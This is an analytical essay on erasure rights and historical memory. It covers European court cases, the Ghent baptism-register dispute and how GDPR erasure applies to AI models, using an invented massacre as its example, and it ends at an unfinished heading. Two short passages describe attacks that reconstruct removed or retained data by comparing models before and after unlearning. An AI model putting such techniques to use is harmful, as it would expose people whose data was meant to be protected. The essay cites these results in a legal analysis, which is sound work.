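Courts can also order newspapers to change their archives. In 1994 the Belgian daily Le Soir reported on several road accidents and named one driver, a doctor the courts call G., who had been drinking and caused a crash that killed two people and injured three. A court convicted him in 2000, and in 2006 he obtained rehabilitation, which in Belgium ends the legal effects of a conviction after the sentence has been served. In 2008 Le Soir put its archive online for free, and a search for his name soon led to the article.

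Le Soir refused to delete the article or remove his name, so G. sued its publisher, Patrick Hurbain. The Belgian courts ordered him to replace the name with the letter X in the online version. Hurbain complained to the European Court of Human Rights that this violated the freedom of the press. In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the Court's Grand Chamber set out seven criteria for such cases:

| What the judges considered | What they found in G.'s case |
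|---|---|
| The nature of the information | The accident was tragic, but not an offence so serious that its importance never fades. |
| The time that had passed | Sixteen years lay between the article and his first request. |
| Its interest today | His name added nothing to the debate on road safety. |
| His fame and later conduct | He wasn't a public figure and hadn't sought attention. |
| The harm to him | Patients and colleagues could easily find the article. |
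| How accessible it was | Anyone could read the archive free of charge. |
| The effect on press freedom | The article stayed online, and the printed edition still had his name. |

The Court ruled against Hurbain by twelve votes to five. It accepted that press archives should generally remain authentic and complete, and said that newspapers don't have to review their archives unless somebody makes a specific request. The five dissenting judges thought the majority had given the archive's integrity too little weight. They preferred a less intrusive remedy, such as delisting, which would have protected G. from casual searches without altering the article.

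The dissent is persuasive about what an archive is for, because once newspapers change old articles, a reader can no longer assume that the online text is what the paper printed. The majority answers that the printed copy still exists, but most readers will never look at it, and a developer who collects the website as training data will get the altered version. In the majority's favor, delisting depends on every search engine agreeing to it, and people could still find the article through the archive's own search function.

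The first criterion should protect most accounts of atrocity, because a massacre is a clear example of an offence that stays important. Its effect on accounts of minor participants is less clear. A driver who brought the soldiers to Selvany may never have faced trial and may have lived quietly since, and several of the criteria would favour him. But historians might need his name to establish which unit was there.

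### The baptismal register in Ghent

The Court of Justice is now considering a case in which a man, called JM in the court papers, wants his name removed from the original record. A priest in the Ghent parish of Bijloke baptised him on 26 June 1955, according to *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase a* (Rijo, 2026). In March 2021, JM asked the Catholic diocese to delete every reference to him from its registers and archives. The diocese recorded that he had left the Church and struck through his entry but left it legible. JM repeated his request and complained to the Belgian Data Protection Authority.

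The Belgian Data Protection Authority ordered erasure in December 2023. In *According to the BE DPA, a baptized person has the right to* (2023), the authority accepts that the Church has a legitimate interest in recording baptisms, since Catholic doctrine allows a person only one. It found that the register served this purpose badly, because the only copy is a paper book in one parish and a priest elsewhere may have no way to check it. It also considered keeping all of JM's data for life disproportionate once he had clearly said he wanted to leave the Church.

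The diocese appealed, and the Brussels court referred five questions to the Court of Justice. The fourth matters most for history. In it, the judges ask whether the exception for archives and research might apply because the book is a historical artefact and the register is "a unique record of historical facts" recorded nowhere else (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-12/25, Bisdom Gent*, 2025).

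On 1 October 2026 Advocate General Laila Medina published her opinion. An advocate general is an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the judges deliberate. *So argumentieren die EuGH-Schlussanträge zum Löschen im Taufbuch* (fxneumann, 2026) explains that Medina thought the Church could lawfully have held JM's data until he objected, even without his consent. Now that he has objected, in her view, the Church needs compelling reasons to keep holding it.

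In the Advocate General's view, preventing a second baptism could be a reason to keep a person's baptism record, but a national court has to decide whether the entry is necessary for this and whose interests weigh more. The court should consider why the person wants the data erased and how a refusal would affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones de la Abogada General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) notes that remaining in the records of a religious community one wants to leave can affect a person's self-determination and sometimes cause distress.

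If the Church loses that argument, it can still try the exception for archiving or historical research. Medina would apply it strictly. An archive has to serve society as a whole, rest on a legal duty to keep records, and give public authorities or the public some form of access. She takes research to mean mainly the work of academic and similar bodies that may ultimately benefit society.

These conditions make sense for a church that calls its administrative files an archive only when somebody wants to leave. They could be a problem for volunteers who collect evidence of war crimes, such as the Syrian Archive, which serves the public but may have no legal duty to keep anything. The regional archive that holds the Selvany testimony would probably have such a duty. If the schoolteacher who recorded it had put it on her own website instead, she would have no such duty and would have to rely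 on research or free expression as grounds for keeping it.

Medina also thinks that crossing out an entry doesn't erase it if people can still read it. The diocese would have to make enough of the data unreadable that people couldn't easily identify JM, but it wouldn't have to tear out a page, and it could keep the fact that a baptism took place at that time and place.

This is a careful compromise, but it may remove more than it seems to. COMECE's *Erasure from baptismal registers* (2026), a position paper by the body representing the EU's Catholic bishops' conferences, points out that an entry also names at least five other people: the two parents, the two godparents and whoever performed the baptism. The parents' names, next to a date, would probably identify the child. To hide JM's identity, the diocese might therefore also have to hide the names of the parents, who haven't asked for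 that.

The paper also lists uses of the registers outside the Church. Irish officials accept a baptismal certificate as evidence when someone registers a grandparent's birth late, and in Poland church registers stand in for civil records destroyed in the Second World War. According to COMECE, registers in wartime Belgium helped prove that a group of Jewish children had been baptised, which prevented their deportation. But the Nazis also used church registers to establish who had Jewish ancestors, which gives people a historical reason to object to being in a permanent register of religion.

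The bishops published a reply to Medina's opinion on 20 November. fxneumann (2026), in *Löschen aus dem Taufbuch*, reports that they agree with her that legitimate interest is the right legal basis, that the Church's interest is compelling and that nobody should remove pages. They object that she treats the register as a list of members rather than a record of events. They also think she gives too little weight to the Church's collective freedom of religion and to the consequences for other sacraments, because a parish uses the same entry to check whether somebody is already married.

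Medina suggested that the entry may be unnecessary because church law also accepts witnesses as proof of a baptism. The bishops reply that such testimony isn't conclusive and that witnesses may no longer be available. The second point is hard to dispute when the baptism took place in 1955.

Their argument about distress is the most important one for other archives. They don't dismiss distress, but they deny that being distressed by the mere existence of a truthful record should be enough to have it erased. If it were, they warn, many other kinds of historical records would be at risk. The warning is fair, though Medina didn't propose anything so general. She left it to a court to weigh each request in light of the reasons for it, and distress over a record that few people can see will often weigh little.

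National authorities have mostly sided with the Church so far. The bishops cite decisions from France, Ireland, Italy, Spain, Poland, Slovenia and Malta, several of which accepted a note in the margin as enough. Similarly, under the UN principles on transitional justice, a person can attach a reply to a disputed file instead of having it deleted. A note or reply suits people who think the record is wrong. But JM doesn't dispute that a priest baptised him, so a note wouldn't resolve his objection, which is to being in the book at all.

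How much historians would lose depends on how many people ask for erasure. The Belgian Church reported 1,270 requests to leave in 2022 and more than 14,000 in 2023, the year of a television series on sexual abuse by clergy. Even the higher figure is a tiny share of the country's baptisms. Kathpress' *EuGH-Fall* quotes Kowatsch, a Vienna scholar of religious law, as saying that deletions would be "a catastrophe" for archival and historical research, which seems exaggerated for the present numbers. But the gaps wouldn't be random, and a historian studying how the abuse scandals drove people from the Church might find many of those people missing from the records.

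Medina's opinion is not a ruling and doesn't bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate. Some reports obscure this. Catholic Culture's *European bishops’ conference rebuts court opinion on deleting baptismal records* calls it a "court opinion" in its headline, and the summary of Nasz Dziennik's *Będą ingerować w księgi chrzcielne?* (2026) attributes it to the Court. According to INFOVATICANA's *El Tribunal de Justicia de la UE resolverá en 2027 si los* (2026), the judgment should come in 2027. The Court often follows its advisers, but it didn't in *Google Spain*. After it rules, the Brussels court must still decide JM's case.

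### When the accused ask to be forgotten

When someone responsible for political violence asks for erasure, the request can conflict with the right to truth. In 2016 the Italian data protection authority refused to make Google delist pages about the crimes a former terrorist had committed in the late 1970s and early 1980s, though he had finished his sentence in 2009. It reasoned that the pages concerned one of the darkest periods in Italian history, in which he had been a leading figure, and that the public still had an interest in them. He had a real interest in starting again, but it is hard for a country to discuss its history of terrorism without naming those responsible.

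Two German murder cases show how much the outcome can depend on the facts. Two men convicted of murdering the actor Walter Sedlmayr in 1990 wanted media archives to remove their names. They lost in the German courts and, in 2018, before the European Court of Human Rights, partly because they had sought publicity for their attempts to reopen the case. In 2019 the German Constitutional Court sided with a man who had killed two people on a yacht in 1981, because searches for his name still led to articles in Der Spiegel's free archive. The court didn't require the magazine to delete anything, but suggested looking for intermediate solutions, such as keeping the articles readable in the archive while making it harder for search engines to find them by his name.

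That approach has clear advantages for atrocities. A researcher who reads about the crime still learns who committed it, and an employer who searches a name doesn't automatically learn about a crime from decades ago. It works less well for victims' families, who often search by name because they want to know where a suspect is now.

Many people responsible for grave abuses were never convicted, so the only trace of what they did may be a dropped investigation. MLex's *Storing staff data from an investigative probe is personal data* (2025) reports on a Bulgarian police officer who says a record of a dropped criminal investigation harmed his career. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised that an employer must erase such data from an employee's personnel file, and that the employee's being a police officer isn't reason enough to keep it. Erasure is fair to an officer who did nothing wrong,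 but if investigators repeatedly drop complaints against the same man, the pattern may be the best evidence of what he did, and deleting each record destroys it. Szpunar's opinion, like Medina's, is advice to the judges. It concerns a personnel file, so it wouldn't necessarily require the prosecutor or a public archive to delete anything.

Sometimes an authority intervenes before anybody has asked for erasure. The Dutch National Archives hold files on about 425,000 people suspected of collaborating with the German occupiers, most of whom never appeared in court. The archive planned to start putting the files online in January 2025, but the Dutch data protection authority warned that this would break privacy law because the files contain sensitive information about people who may still be alive. The archive published a searchable list of names instead, and readers had to visit The Hague to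 see the files. Anyone could therefore learn from the list that a person had been suspected, but only people who visited could learn whether investigators had cleared him.

Spanish law, unlike the GDPR itself, lets relatives request the erasure of a dead person's data. In 2019 the son of Antonio Luis Baena Tocón asked the University of Alicante to remove his father's name from the online work of Juan Antonio Ríos Carratalá, a professor there. Ríos Carratalá had written about Baena Tocón, who served as a secretary in the proceedings against the Spanish poet Miguel Hernández. A Francoist military court sentenced Hernández to death in 1940. Franco commuted the sentence that year, and Hernández died in prison in 1942.

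The university agreed at first, but reversed its decision that summer after Ríos Carratalá objected and other academics protested. The son could have published a reply to the articles instead. He may have sincerely believed that they wronged his father, and historians do make mistakes, but the university had come close to removing from public view the name of a man who took part in a political trial. It reversed the decision because Ríos Carratalá worked there and learned of it. If the son had persuaded a search engine company instead, Ríos Carratalá might never have found out.

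## Can the right to erasure be used against an AI model?

If the retired officer finds that a chatbot names him as the man who led the soldiers into Selvany, he can ask the developer to erase his personal data, as he might ask a newspaper or a search engine. If the developer's training data includes a copy of the newspaper report, Article 17 clearly applies to that copy, because it is ordinary stored text. Whether it also applies to the model depends on whether the weights contain personal data.

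### When does a model hold personal data?

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models don't store personal data. On this view the weights contain only statistical relationships between fragments of words, so people have rights over what a chatbot tells others about them but not over the model. That September the Irish authority asked for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities agree on common positions.

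The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) rejects Hamburg's view as a general rule. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract their data directly from the model or obtain it by asking questions, even by accident. Authorities have to consider every method that anyone is reasonably likely to use, so a model that strangers can download may need stricter testing than one that only employees can access.

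A model fails this test if it has memorised information about even one person. A chatbot that can tell users when a living politician was born presumably fails, and a model that passed would probably be unable to name the living officers who commanded a regiment. But the test doesn't show whether the model has learned anything about the officer from Selvany, whose name may have appeared only once in its training data. The opinion guides authorities but doesn't bind the courts.

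A developer also needs a legal basis for training on personal data. If it relies on its "legitimate interest", it must weigh that interest against people's rights, and the EDPB lists measures that can count in its favour. The developer could replace real names in the training text with invented ones, leave out publications that might expose someone to harm, or grant erasure requests even when none of the six legal grounds applies. These are good ideas for old forum posts. In an account of Selvany, though, an invented name for the commander would be false, and survivors' testimony might be left out because it could expose someone to harm. The EDPB recommends fake names mainly where the content doesn't matter for training, but its list doesn't require developers to consider what readers would lose.

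*Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) reports that OpenAI told Italy's data protection authority it excluded websites with large volumes of personal data. An online memorial listing a war's victims could fit that description, although the GDPR doesn't cover the personal data of dead people.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, which might have helped developers argue that their models contain none. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they kept the existing definition. The European Parliament still had to settle its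 position before negotiations could begin.

Another Commission proposal (reprinted by the Council of European Dentists, CED 2026) covers sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin, religion or political opinions. A developer that found such data in its training set or model would have to remove them or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep them out of the model's answers. The Commission's main example of disproportionate effort is having to re-engineer the model (Out-Law News). An output filter would therefore often satisfy the law for data that a model has memorised.

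A filter would do less harm to historical material than removal, but the duty to remove comes first, and it could badly damage the record of atrocities. People usually commit massacres because of the victims' religion, ethnicity or politics, so testimony about a massacre is full of sensitive data about survivors who may still be alive. The Council of the EU's presidency suggested limiting the new rule to sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, proposes that the duty last for the model's whole life.

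The member states also want to make it easier to justify training on personal data. noyb's *AI*, a statement by an Austrian privacy group, calls their text a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. This is a campaigner's interpretation, and White also mentions safeguards. If noyb is right, few people could still demand erasure by arguing that a developer had no legal basis for using their data. People would mostly have to rely on their right to object, which the text keeps.

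### Finding the officer in the model

Even a valid request is difficult to carry out in practice. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulties from the model itself to the companies that build on it. The developer first has to find out what the model has learned about the officer. Searching the training data isn't enough, because a model forgets much of what it was trained on and can also infer or invent details that were never in the data.

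The usual technical method is to plant random pieces of information in the training data and test later whether the model leaks them. This measures how much a model leaks in general, so the officer can't learn anything from it about his own case. It is also useless to a company that runs a model somebody else trained. Article 11 of the GDPR adds a complication, because a controller doesn't have to collect extra information just to identify someone.

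France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepts that developers generally can't identify a particular person inside a model. A developer that shows it can't may be able to refuse an erasure request. Grasshoff and colleagues rightly call this a dangerous loophole if authorities interpret it too broadly. Every neighbour could learn from the chatbot what the officer did in Selvany while its developer truthfully reported that it couldn't locate him in the weights. It seems fairer to let the officer use saved answers to prove that he can be identified, and the EDPB suggests that developers accept such reports and try to reproduce the answers.

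### Can he demand a new model?

Suppose the developer confirms that the model has retained his personal data. In *Algorithms that forget* (2023), the legal scholar Bjørn Aslak Juliussen and two colleagues argue that he can demand full retraining, since no other method has been proven to guarantee that his data are gone. The CNIL, however, considers retraining so expensive that a developer may in principle refuse it, and treats filters as a fallback when all other measures would be disproportionate.

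The wording of Article 17 favours Juliussen. It mentions cost only when requiring a controller to inform others who hold the data, not when requiring it to erase its own copy. But letting each of several hundred million people order a new model would be unworkable, and courts are unlikely to enforce the right that way. Developers train new models regularly anyway, so they could collect requests and leave the material out of the next one. The officer would have to wait, perhaps for a year, with a filter in the meantime. That is a reasonable compromise if the request is justified, but material removed by mistake would also stay out until at least the model after that.

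Unlearning is cheaper, but it has technical limits and can harm the person it is meant to help. Grasshoff and colleagues cite studies in which attackers reconstructed the removed data by comparing a model before and after unlearning. A historian who suspects a secret removal would compare versions in much the same way, so anything that helps historians detect a removal may also help a stalker recover the removed data.

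### Copies that nobody tracks

Other companies adapt a model, combine it with others and pass on the resulting models. Grasshoff and colleagues call these "models in the dark" because a company typically doesn't know who is more than one step away from it in the chain. The officer may get his name removed from one model while dozens of others, built on an earlier version, still output his name.

The developer's duties depend on how it distributes the model. If people can use the model only through the developer's own service, one update is enough. If the developer has supplied the model to particular companies, it must try to tell them about the request. The CNIL would also have the developer send them a corrected version and require them by contract to use it. If anyone can download the model, the developer only has to take reasonable steps to tell others about the request. Meta's Llama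 models had been downloaded more than a billion times by March 2025, so reasonable steps won't reach most copies.

This last duty applies to erasure but has no equivalent for correction. Suppose a model wrongly describes one of the Selvany survivors as an informer. If she asks for erasure, the developer must make some effort to tell the people who downloaded the model, but it has no comparable duty if she asks for a correction, which would be better for her and for the historical record. The law thus gives her a reason to ask for erasure even though she would prefer a correction.

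### What happened to the complaints against OpenAI

In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had told him it couldn't correct the date. It could filter prompts containing his name, but that would also block everything else about him. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI by then had its European base, and the Irish authority was still working on it in March 2025.

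That month noyb filed another complaint in Norway, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons, but gave his home town and the number and sex of his children correctly. OpenAI had since connected ChatGPT to web search, and it no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the falsehood might still be in the model, which neither noyb nor Holmen could check. No authority appears to have published a decision on either complaint.

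Italy's authority, the Garante, acted much faster. In March 2023 it temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. It lifted the ban after a few weeks on several conditions, including that OpenAI give people a way to request correction or erasure. According to Chiara, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, mainly because the company hadn't identified a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT, hadn't properly informed people, and hadn't checked users' ages. The Garante asked the Irish authority to consider whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate enough.

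On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads on cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Garante decided. The Garante replied that the violations it had punished were over by February 2024. The judge held that this made no difference, because a case without a final decision moves to the new lead authority.

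The law professor Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga object in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the judge never explained how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If Ireland can't punish that conduct, no authority can. They add that DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating, might escape pending fines by opening an EU office at the right moment. They have a good point, but the judgment comes from a single judge at first instance, and PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* noted in June that the Garante could still appeal.

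The judge examined only one of OpenAI's ten objections, so the court didn't rule on whether the training had been lawful, let alone whether a person can demand erasure from a model. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its subtitle, "One Fine, Zero Survivors".

### The names ChatGPT wouldn't write

In late November 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it reached the name "David Mayer". They soon found other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain and Guido Scorza. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had actually reported it. Turley, an American law professor, had found that ChatGPT accused him of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article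 that didn't exist. Scorza sat on the board of the Garante.

OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it restored the name within days. Other names stayed blocked. The same models could reportedly still produce the names when developers used them through OpenAI's programming interface, which suggests that a filter in ChatGPT was blocking the names and that the models' weights hadn't changed.

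Nobody outside OpenAI knows which David Mayer the tool was meant to protect, if any. Many users suspected it was the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, who told The Guardian that he had never asked for such protection. Another David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, died in 2023. He had years of trouble because a Chechen militant had used his name as an alias and it was on a US security list. For a few days, ChatGPT couldn't discuss the historian's books.

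For someone like Hood, a block is understandable. He had a strong claim to stop a serious lie, and OpenAI couldn't reliably correct the model. But the procedure was bad in almost every respect:

- **Notice.** OpenAI didn't announce the blocks, and other people called Brian Hood had no chance to object.
- **Reasons.** The error message gave none. OpenAI later gave a one-sentence explanation for David Mayer and little or nothing for the others.
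- **Appeal.** People could ask OpenAI to remove personal data, but there was apparently no procedure for asking it to restore a name. What got "David Mayer" restored was publicity.

The blocks also removed far more than their purpose required. Delisting affects only searches for a person's name, but ChatGPT's filter stopped any answer that contained the name, even if the user had asked about something else. Suppose the officer from Selvany shares his name with one of the dead in the burial register. If he obtained a block like this, a chatbot listing the 140 victims would stop when it reached that name. The user would at least see an error message. If the filter instead made the model skip the name and continue, hardly anyone would notice that the list had only 139 names.

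A developer could design a narrower filter that blocks the officer's name only when it appears with his regiment or town. The developer would then have to store more information about him to stop mentioning him. That is awkward for a company that claims to have forgotten him, but it is still better than blocking mentions of everyone who shares his name.

### Orders to delete a whole model

Regulators can order more erasure than an individual can request. Under the EDPB's opinion, an authority that finds a model was trained unlawfully can order the developer to erase part of the training data or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset, the model or both. The order has to be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. If the developer has already made the model anonymous, it can lawfully stay in use even though it was trained unlawfully.

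For several years, the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models built with data they had no right to use. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had built facial recognition from its users' pictures and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. Such orders are a strong deterrent, because a company allowed to keep the model would still profit from the data.

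Everalbum's models did one job, and nobody used them to learn about the past. A general language model may contain both the Selvany testimony, which the archive published lawfully, and medical files that the developer took from a hacked database. Deleting the model removes both, and nobody in a case about the medical files would have any reason to mention the testimony. The developer can train a new model on the testimony only if it still has a copy. If the authority has also ordered the whole dataset deleted, the developer must collect everything again, and the archive's pages may no longer be online.

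Because an order to delete a model removes the whole product, a government can't use it to make a popular model forget a single massacre without everybody noticing. A government could still use data protection as a pretext for removing a model whose output it dislikes, so the authority that issues the order needs to be independent and the order open to appeal.

### May a developer claim the exceptions?

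If the officer's request is otherwise valid, the developer can refuse it only under one of Article 17's exceptions. The exception for freedom of expression and information is the most promising. In a 2019 case about delisting, the Court of Justice held that a search engine must weigh the person's rights against internet users' freedom to receive information. A student who asks a chatbot who commanded the soldiers at Selvany has the same interest as one who uses a search engine. The Court has also interpreted journalism broadly enough that it might include filming inside a police station and posting the video on YouTube.

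There are two good arguments against the developer. In *Google Spain* the Court doubted that a search engine could claim the special protection journalists have, and a developer that never read the report on Selvany is even less like a journalist. A developer that claims to exercise editorial judgement may also find it harder to deny responsibility when its chatbot produces defamation or Holocaust denial.

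Accuracy is the bigger problem. In 2022 the Court held that freedom of information can't prevail if a significant part of the information is manifestly false. Chatbots tend to invent details about obscure people. If the model correctly names the officer as the commander but adds a conviction he never received, he can prove the second claim false. A newspaper would delete that sentence and keep the rest. But if the developer can't correct one detail without blocking everything, as OpenAI told noyb's client, removing the invented conviction may also remove the true account.

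The archiving exception to the right to erasure fits AI models poorly. Advocate General Medina would reserve it for archives with a legal duty to keep records, a duty AI companies don't have. A model is also a bad archive in the ordinary sense, because nobody can retrieve the original documents from it. The developer's stored training data are closer to an archive, but companies rarely let the public see them.

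Whether the exemption for research applies is harder to decide. The GDPR's recitals, which explain its purpose, call for a broad interpretation of research that includes technological development and privately funded work. A university that trains a model to study old newspapers could plausibly rely on this. A company that sells a chatbot to millions of people is mostly running a business, even if it publishes papers about the chatbot, and Medina's narrower view of research would probably exclude it. In any case, removing one name from trillions of tokens would almost never impair the research seriously enough for the exemption to apply.

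The exception for expression and information ought to protect a developer whose model gives a true account of who gave the orders at Selvany, and a court that followed the delisting cases would probably agree. But the exception allows the developer to refuse erasure without obliging it to, and the EDPB counts it in a developer's favour if it erases more than the law demands. A newspaper may defend its report because a journalist is proud of it, but the developer has no such attachment to one sentence about one officer and can add his name to a filter with almost no effort.

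## How do the safeguards compare, and which of them work for AI models?

Data protection law allows a developer to defend a true account of Selvany, but gives it more reason to erase one. Transitional justice and memory law protect some of the people whom erasure rights ignore, though each ignores somebody else. These are the usual rules in the three fields, which individual countries don't always follow:

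| | Transitional justice | Memory law | Erasure rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask? | Victims, their families and people named in the files | Prosecutors, and under some laws private organisations or relatives | The living person whom the data concern |
| Who decides? | A truth commission, an archive, or a court that supervises a settlement | Parliament writes the rule and judges apply it | Whoever holds the data, then an authority or a court |
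| Who must hear of it? | Anyone a commission plans to name, and witnesses whose testimony it may disclose | The public, because the law is public, and the defendant | The person who asked, but usually not publishers or readers |
| What must someone prove? | A commission must try to corroborate an accusation before naming anyone | That a statement breaks the law and, in Europe, that punishing it is necessary in a democratic society | That one of six grounds applies and none of five exceptions does |
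| Does anyone publish the reasons? | Yes, in a final report, though some evidence may stay confidential | Yes, in parliamentary debates and judgments | Seldom, unless an authority or court rules on the case |
| Who hears appeals? | The courts, where national law allows it | Higher courts and, in much of Europe, the European Court of Human Rights | A data protection authority, then the courts |
| What time limits apply? | None on victims' right to know, but a commission eventually closes | Usually none, so the law stands until someone repeals it or strikes it down | One month to answer, or three if the controller needs longer |
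| Does the original survive? | It should, under seal if necessary, but Canada's compensation files won't | Usually, though quoting it may be risky | After delisting, yes; after erasure, only if somebody else has a copy |
| How can people undo a mistake? | By attaching a reply or reopening a sealed file | By acquittal or repeal | By restoring the link, or from somebody else's copy |

### Who each procedure leaves out

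The retired officer from Selvany can start an erasure case with a letter, and people who might want to read about him have no part in the case. According to Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*, software, Google staff and outside contractors decide on delisting requests. They consider whether the public has an interest in the page, and they apply the test from *Google Spain* "based on the information that the requester provides", which is unlikely to include the information that counts against the officer.

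Google says that a website's owner can ask it to review a decision. But Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* reports that Google's notices to publishers no longer list the affected pages, because of a Swedish decision that took effect in December 2023. A newspaper would therefore have to guess which article a notice was about before asking for a review.

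Transitional justice does much more to hear victims, but the bodies that hear them don't last. *Updated Set of principles for the protection and promotion of human rights* (Orentlicher, 2005), which sets out the UN principles against impunity, defines truth commissions as "official, temporary" bodies. International tribunals close too, which leads to disputes over who should have their files. News items collected by the International Council on Archives' Section on Archives and Human Rights (2026) report two such disputes from June. The UN Security Council debated whether to close the body that is finishing the work of two international criminal tribunals, and Rwanda again asked for the Rwanda tribunal's archives to move to Kigali. Rwanda argues that the records belong where the genocide happened. But whoever takes over a tribunal's files also becomes responsible for keeping its promises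 to witnesses, and a government may be tempted to break them.

A temporary mandate works poorly for AI models. A truth commission decides once what to publish and what to seal, but a developer decides again each time it trains a model. If the commission closed ten years ago, there may be nobody left to tell the developer what the commission promised.

Memory law has the best claim to represent the public, because an elected parliament passes it openly. But the majority behind the law may include the people who committed the crimes, or their heirs. A minority whose dead are missing from the official account often can't appeal the way a person prosecuted under the law can, because nobody has charged it with anything. That minority needs independent judges willing to hear its complaint.

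### Three invented cases

The fields would treat some requests alike and others very differently. The three cases that follow are invented.

A truth commission heard survivors of Selvany in private and promised them confidentiality. Someone later leaked the transcripts, a crawler collected them, and a chatbot now repeats what one woman said about the soldiers who raped her. She wants the developer to remove her testimony.

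The UN principles support her request, because the commission promised her confidentiality. The commission's archive would keep the transcript under seal, and its public report could still state that soldiers raped women at Selvany. Erasure law supports it too, because the developer would struggle to justify keeping such a leaked transcript. While considering her request, the developer could restrict the data (store them without using them), as the European Data Protection Board suggests when a controller needs time to decide. Memory law would barely help her, since it protects accounts of events, not witnesses' privacy. Under a law that protects the army's reputation, a prosecutor might want the same passage removed because it accuses soldiers.

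The fields also differ over what happens when she dies. The principles set no expiry date for a promise of confidentiality, but the GDPR stops protecting her, so her daughter would have to rely on national law or the developer's goodwill.

In another case, a district official signed the order for the lorries that took the soldiers to Selvany. A court convicted him, and he served eight years. He has lived quietly since and wants chatbots to stop mentioning the conviction.

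Transitional justice gives him a right of reply but no right to removal. He doesn't dispute the conviction, so a reply would hardly help him. A memory law like France's would, if anything, be a reason to keep the judgment, because its ban on denial is based on court findings.

Erasure law is the only one of the three in which he has a real chance. Requests like his are common. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* found that 17 percent of the pages Google delisted concerned the requester's legal history. Google says it tends to favour delisting when a conviction is spent, meaning that it no longer counts against the person legally, but it also considers the nature of the crime and whether the person held public office. He would probably lose on both counts. If he did win, the closest equivalent of delisting would be a filter that withheld the conviction from anyone who asked only about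 him by name, but still named him to anyone who asked who was convicted over Selvany. That seems a fair compromise for a minor participant but too generous for the commander.

In the last case, which involves no private person, an interior ministry cites national security in ordering every company that offers a chatbot in the country to remove all material on the Selvany killings.

The UN principles are the strictest on this point. Even to withhold such files from a court or a truth commission on security grounds, a government must have a basis in law, show that the restriction is necessary in a democratic society, and accept review by an independent court. It should need at least as good a case to keep the history from everybody. The principles also bar governments from using formal rules on access for censorship.

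The ministry has no right to erasure under data protection law, because it isn't a living person. But a legal duty to erase is one of the six grounds for erasure, so a member state could try to create such a duty by statute. The duty would cover only personal data, and courts could still test it against fundamental rights. The ministry could also encourage its former soldiers to send in individual requests. Because each request is decided separately, people might not notice that together the requests had removed the regiment.

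Only memory law might give the ministry what it wants. If parliament had passed a suitable law, the outcome would depend on the judges. The European Court of Human Rights would ask whether the removal was necessary and would probably find that it wasn't, but courts that follow the government would let the order stand.

All three fields allow protecting the woman without hiding the massacre. They differ on the official because only erasure law treats the passage of time as a reason to remove something, and on the ministry because only memory law lets the state choose the public account of an event. This suggests that developers can often handle a request about a private person quietly, but should make a request to remove an event public from the start.

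### Which rules carry over to a model?

Several of the safeguards need no technical change. A developer can require proof of a ground for removal, record its own reasons and send disputes to an outside body as easily as an archive can. That body would need to see the evidence, which for a model includes the filter and the documents it caught as well as the answers users get.

A right to ask for removal also carries over to AI models, but granting every request promptly and precisely can harm other people. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, prove that for certain tasks, someone who controls only a few items in a dataset could reconstruct almost all the rest by having those items deleted. The attack works against systems that imitate perfect retraining, which is the usual standard for unlearning. The proof covers specially chosen tasks,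 so it doesn't show that anyone could do this to a chatbot. Still, developers have reason to be careful with exact deletion on demand when the data include confidential testimony.

Users have no right to ask for something to be put back. The survivors' grandchildren can't use Article 17 to object to the removal of the schoolteacher's recordings, because they aren't asking for erasure. A developer could accept their objection through the web form it uses for removal requests.

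Notice works for sources but hardly for users. A developer usually knows which website a document came from and could tell the archive that it plans to drop the testimony. It can't identify the students who would have asked about Selvany next year, so it could notify them only through a public announcement.

Deadlines depend on the method, because a developer can switch on a filter within a month but needs much longer to train a model without the material. Expiry dates are easy to add to a filter. With a retrained model, it makes sense to review the decision before the next training run, when the developer has to decide anyway whether to include the documents.

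The survival of the original is the hardest safeguard to transfer to AI models. When Google delists a newspaper report, the newspaper still has it, and a sealed file is still in the archive. A model retrained to forget testimony contains no sealed version that someone could reopen.

### Keeping a copy

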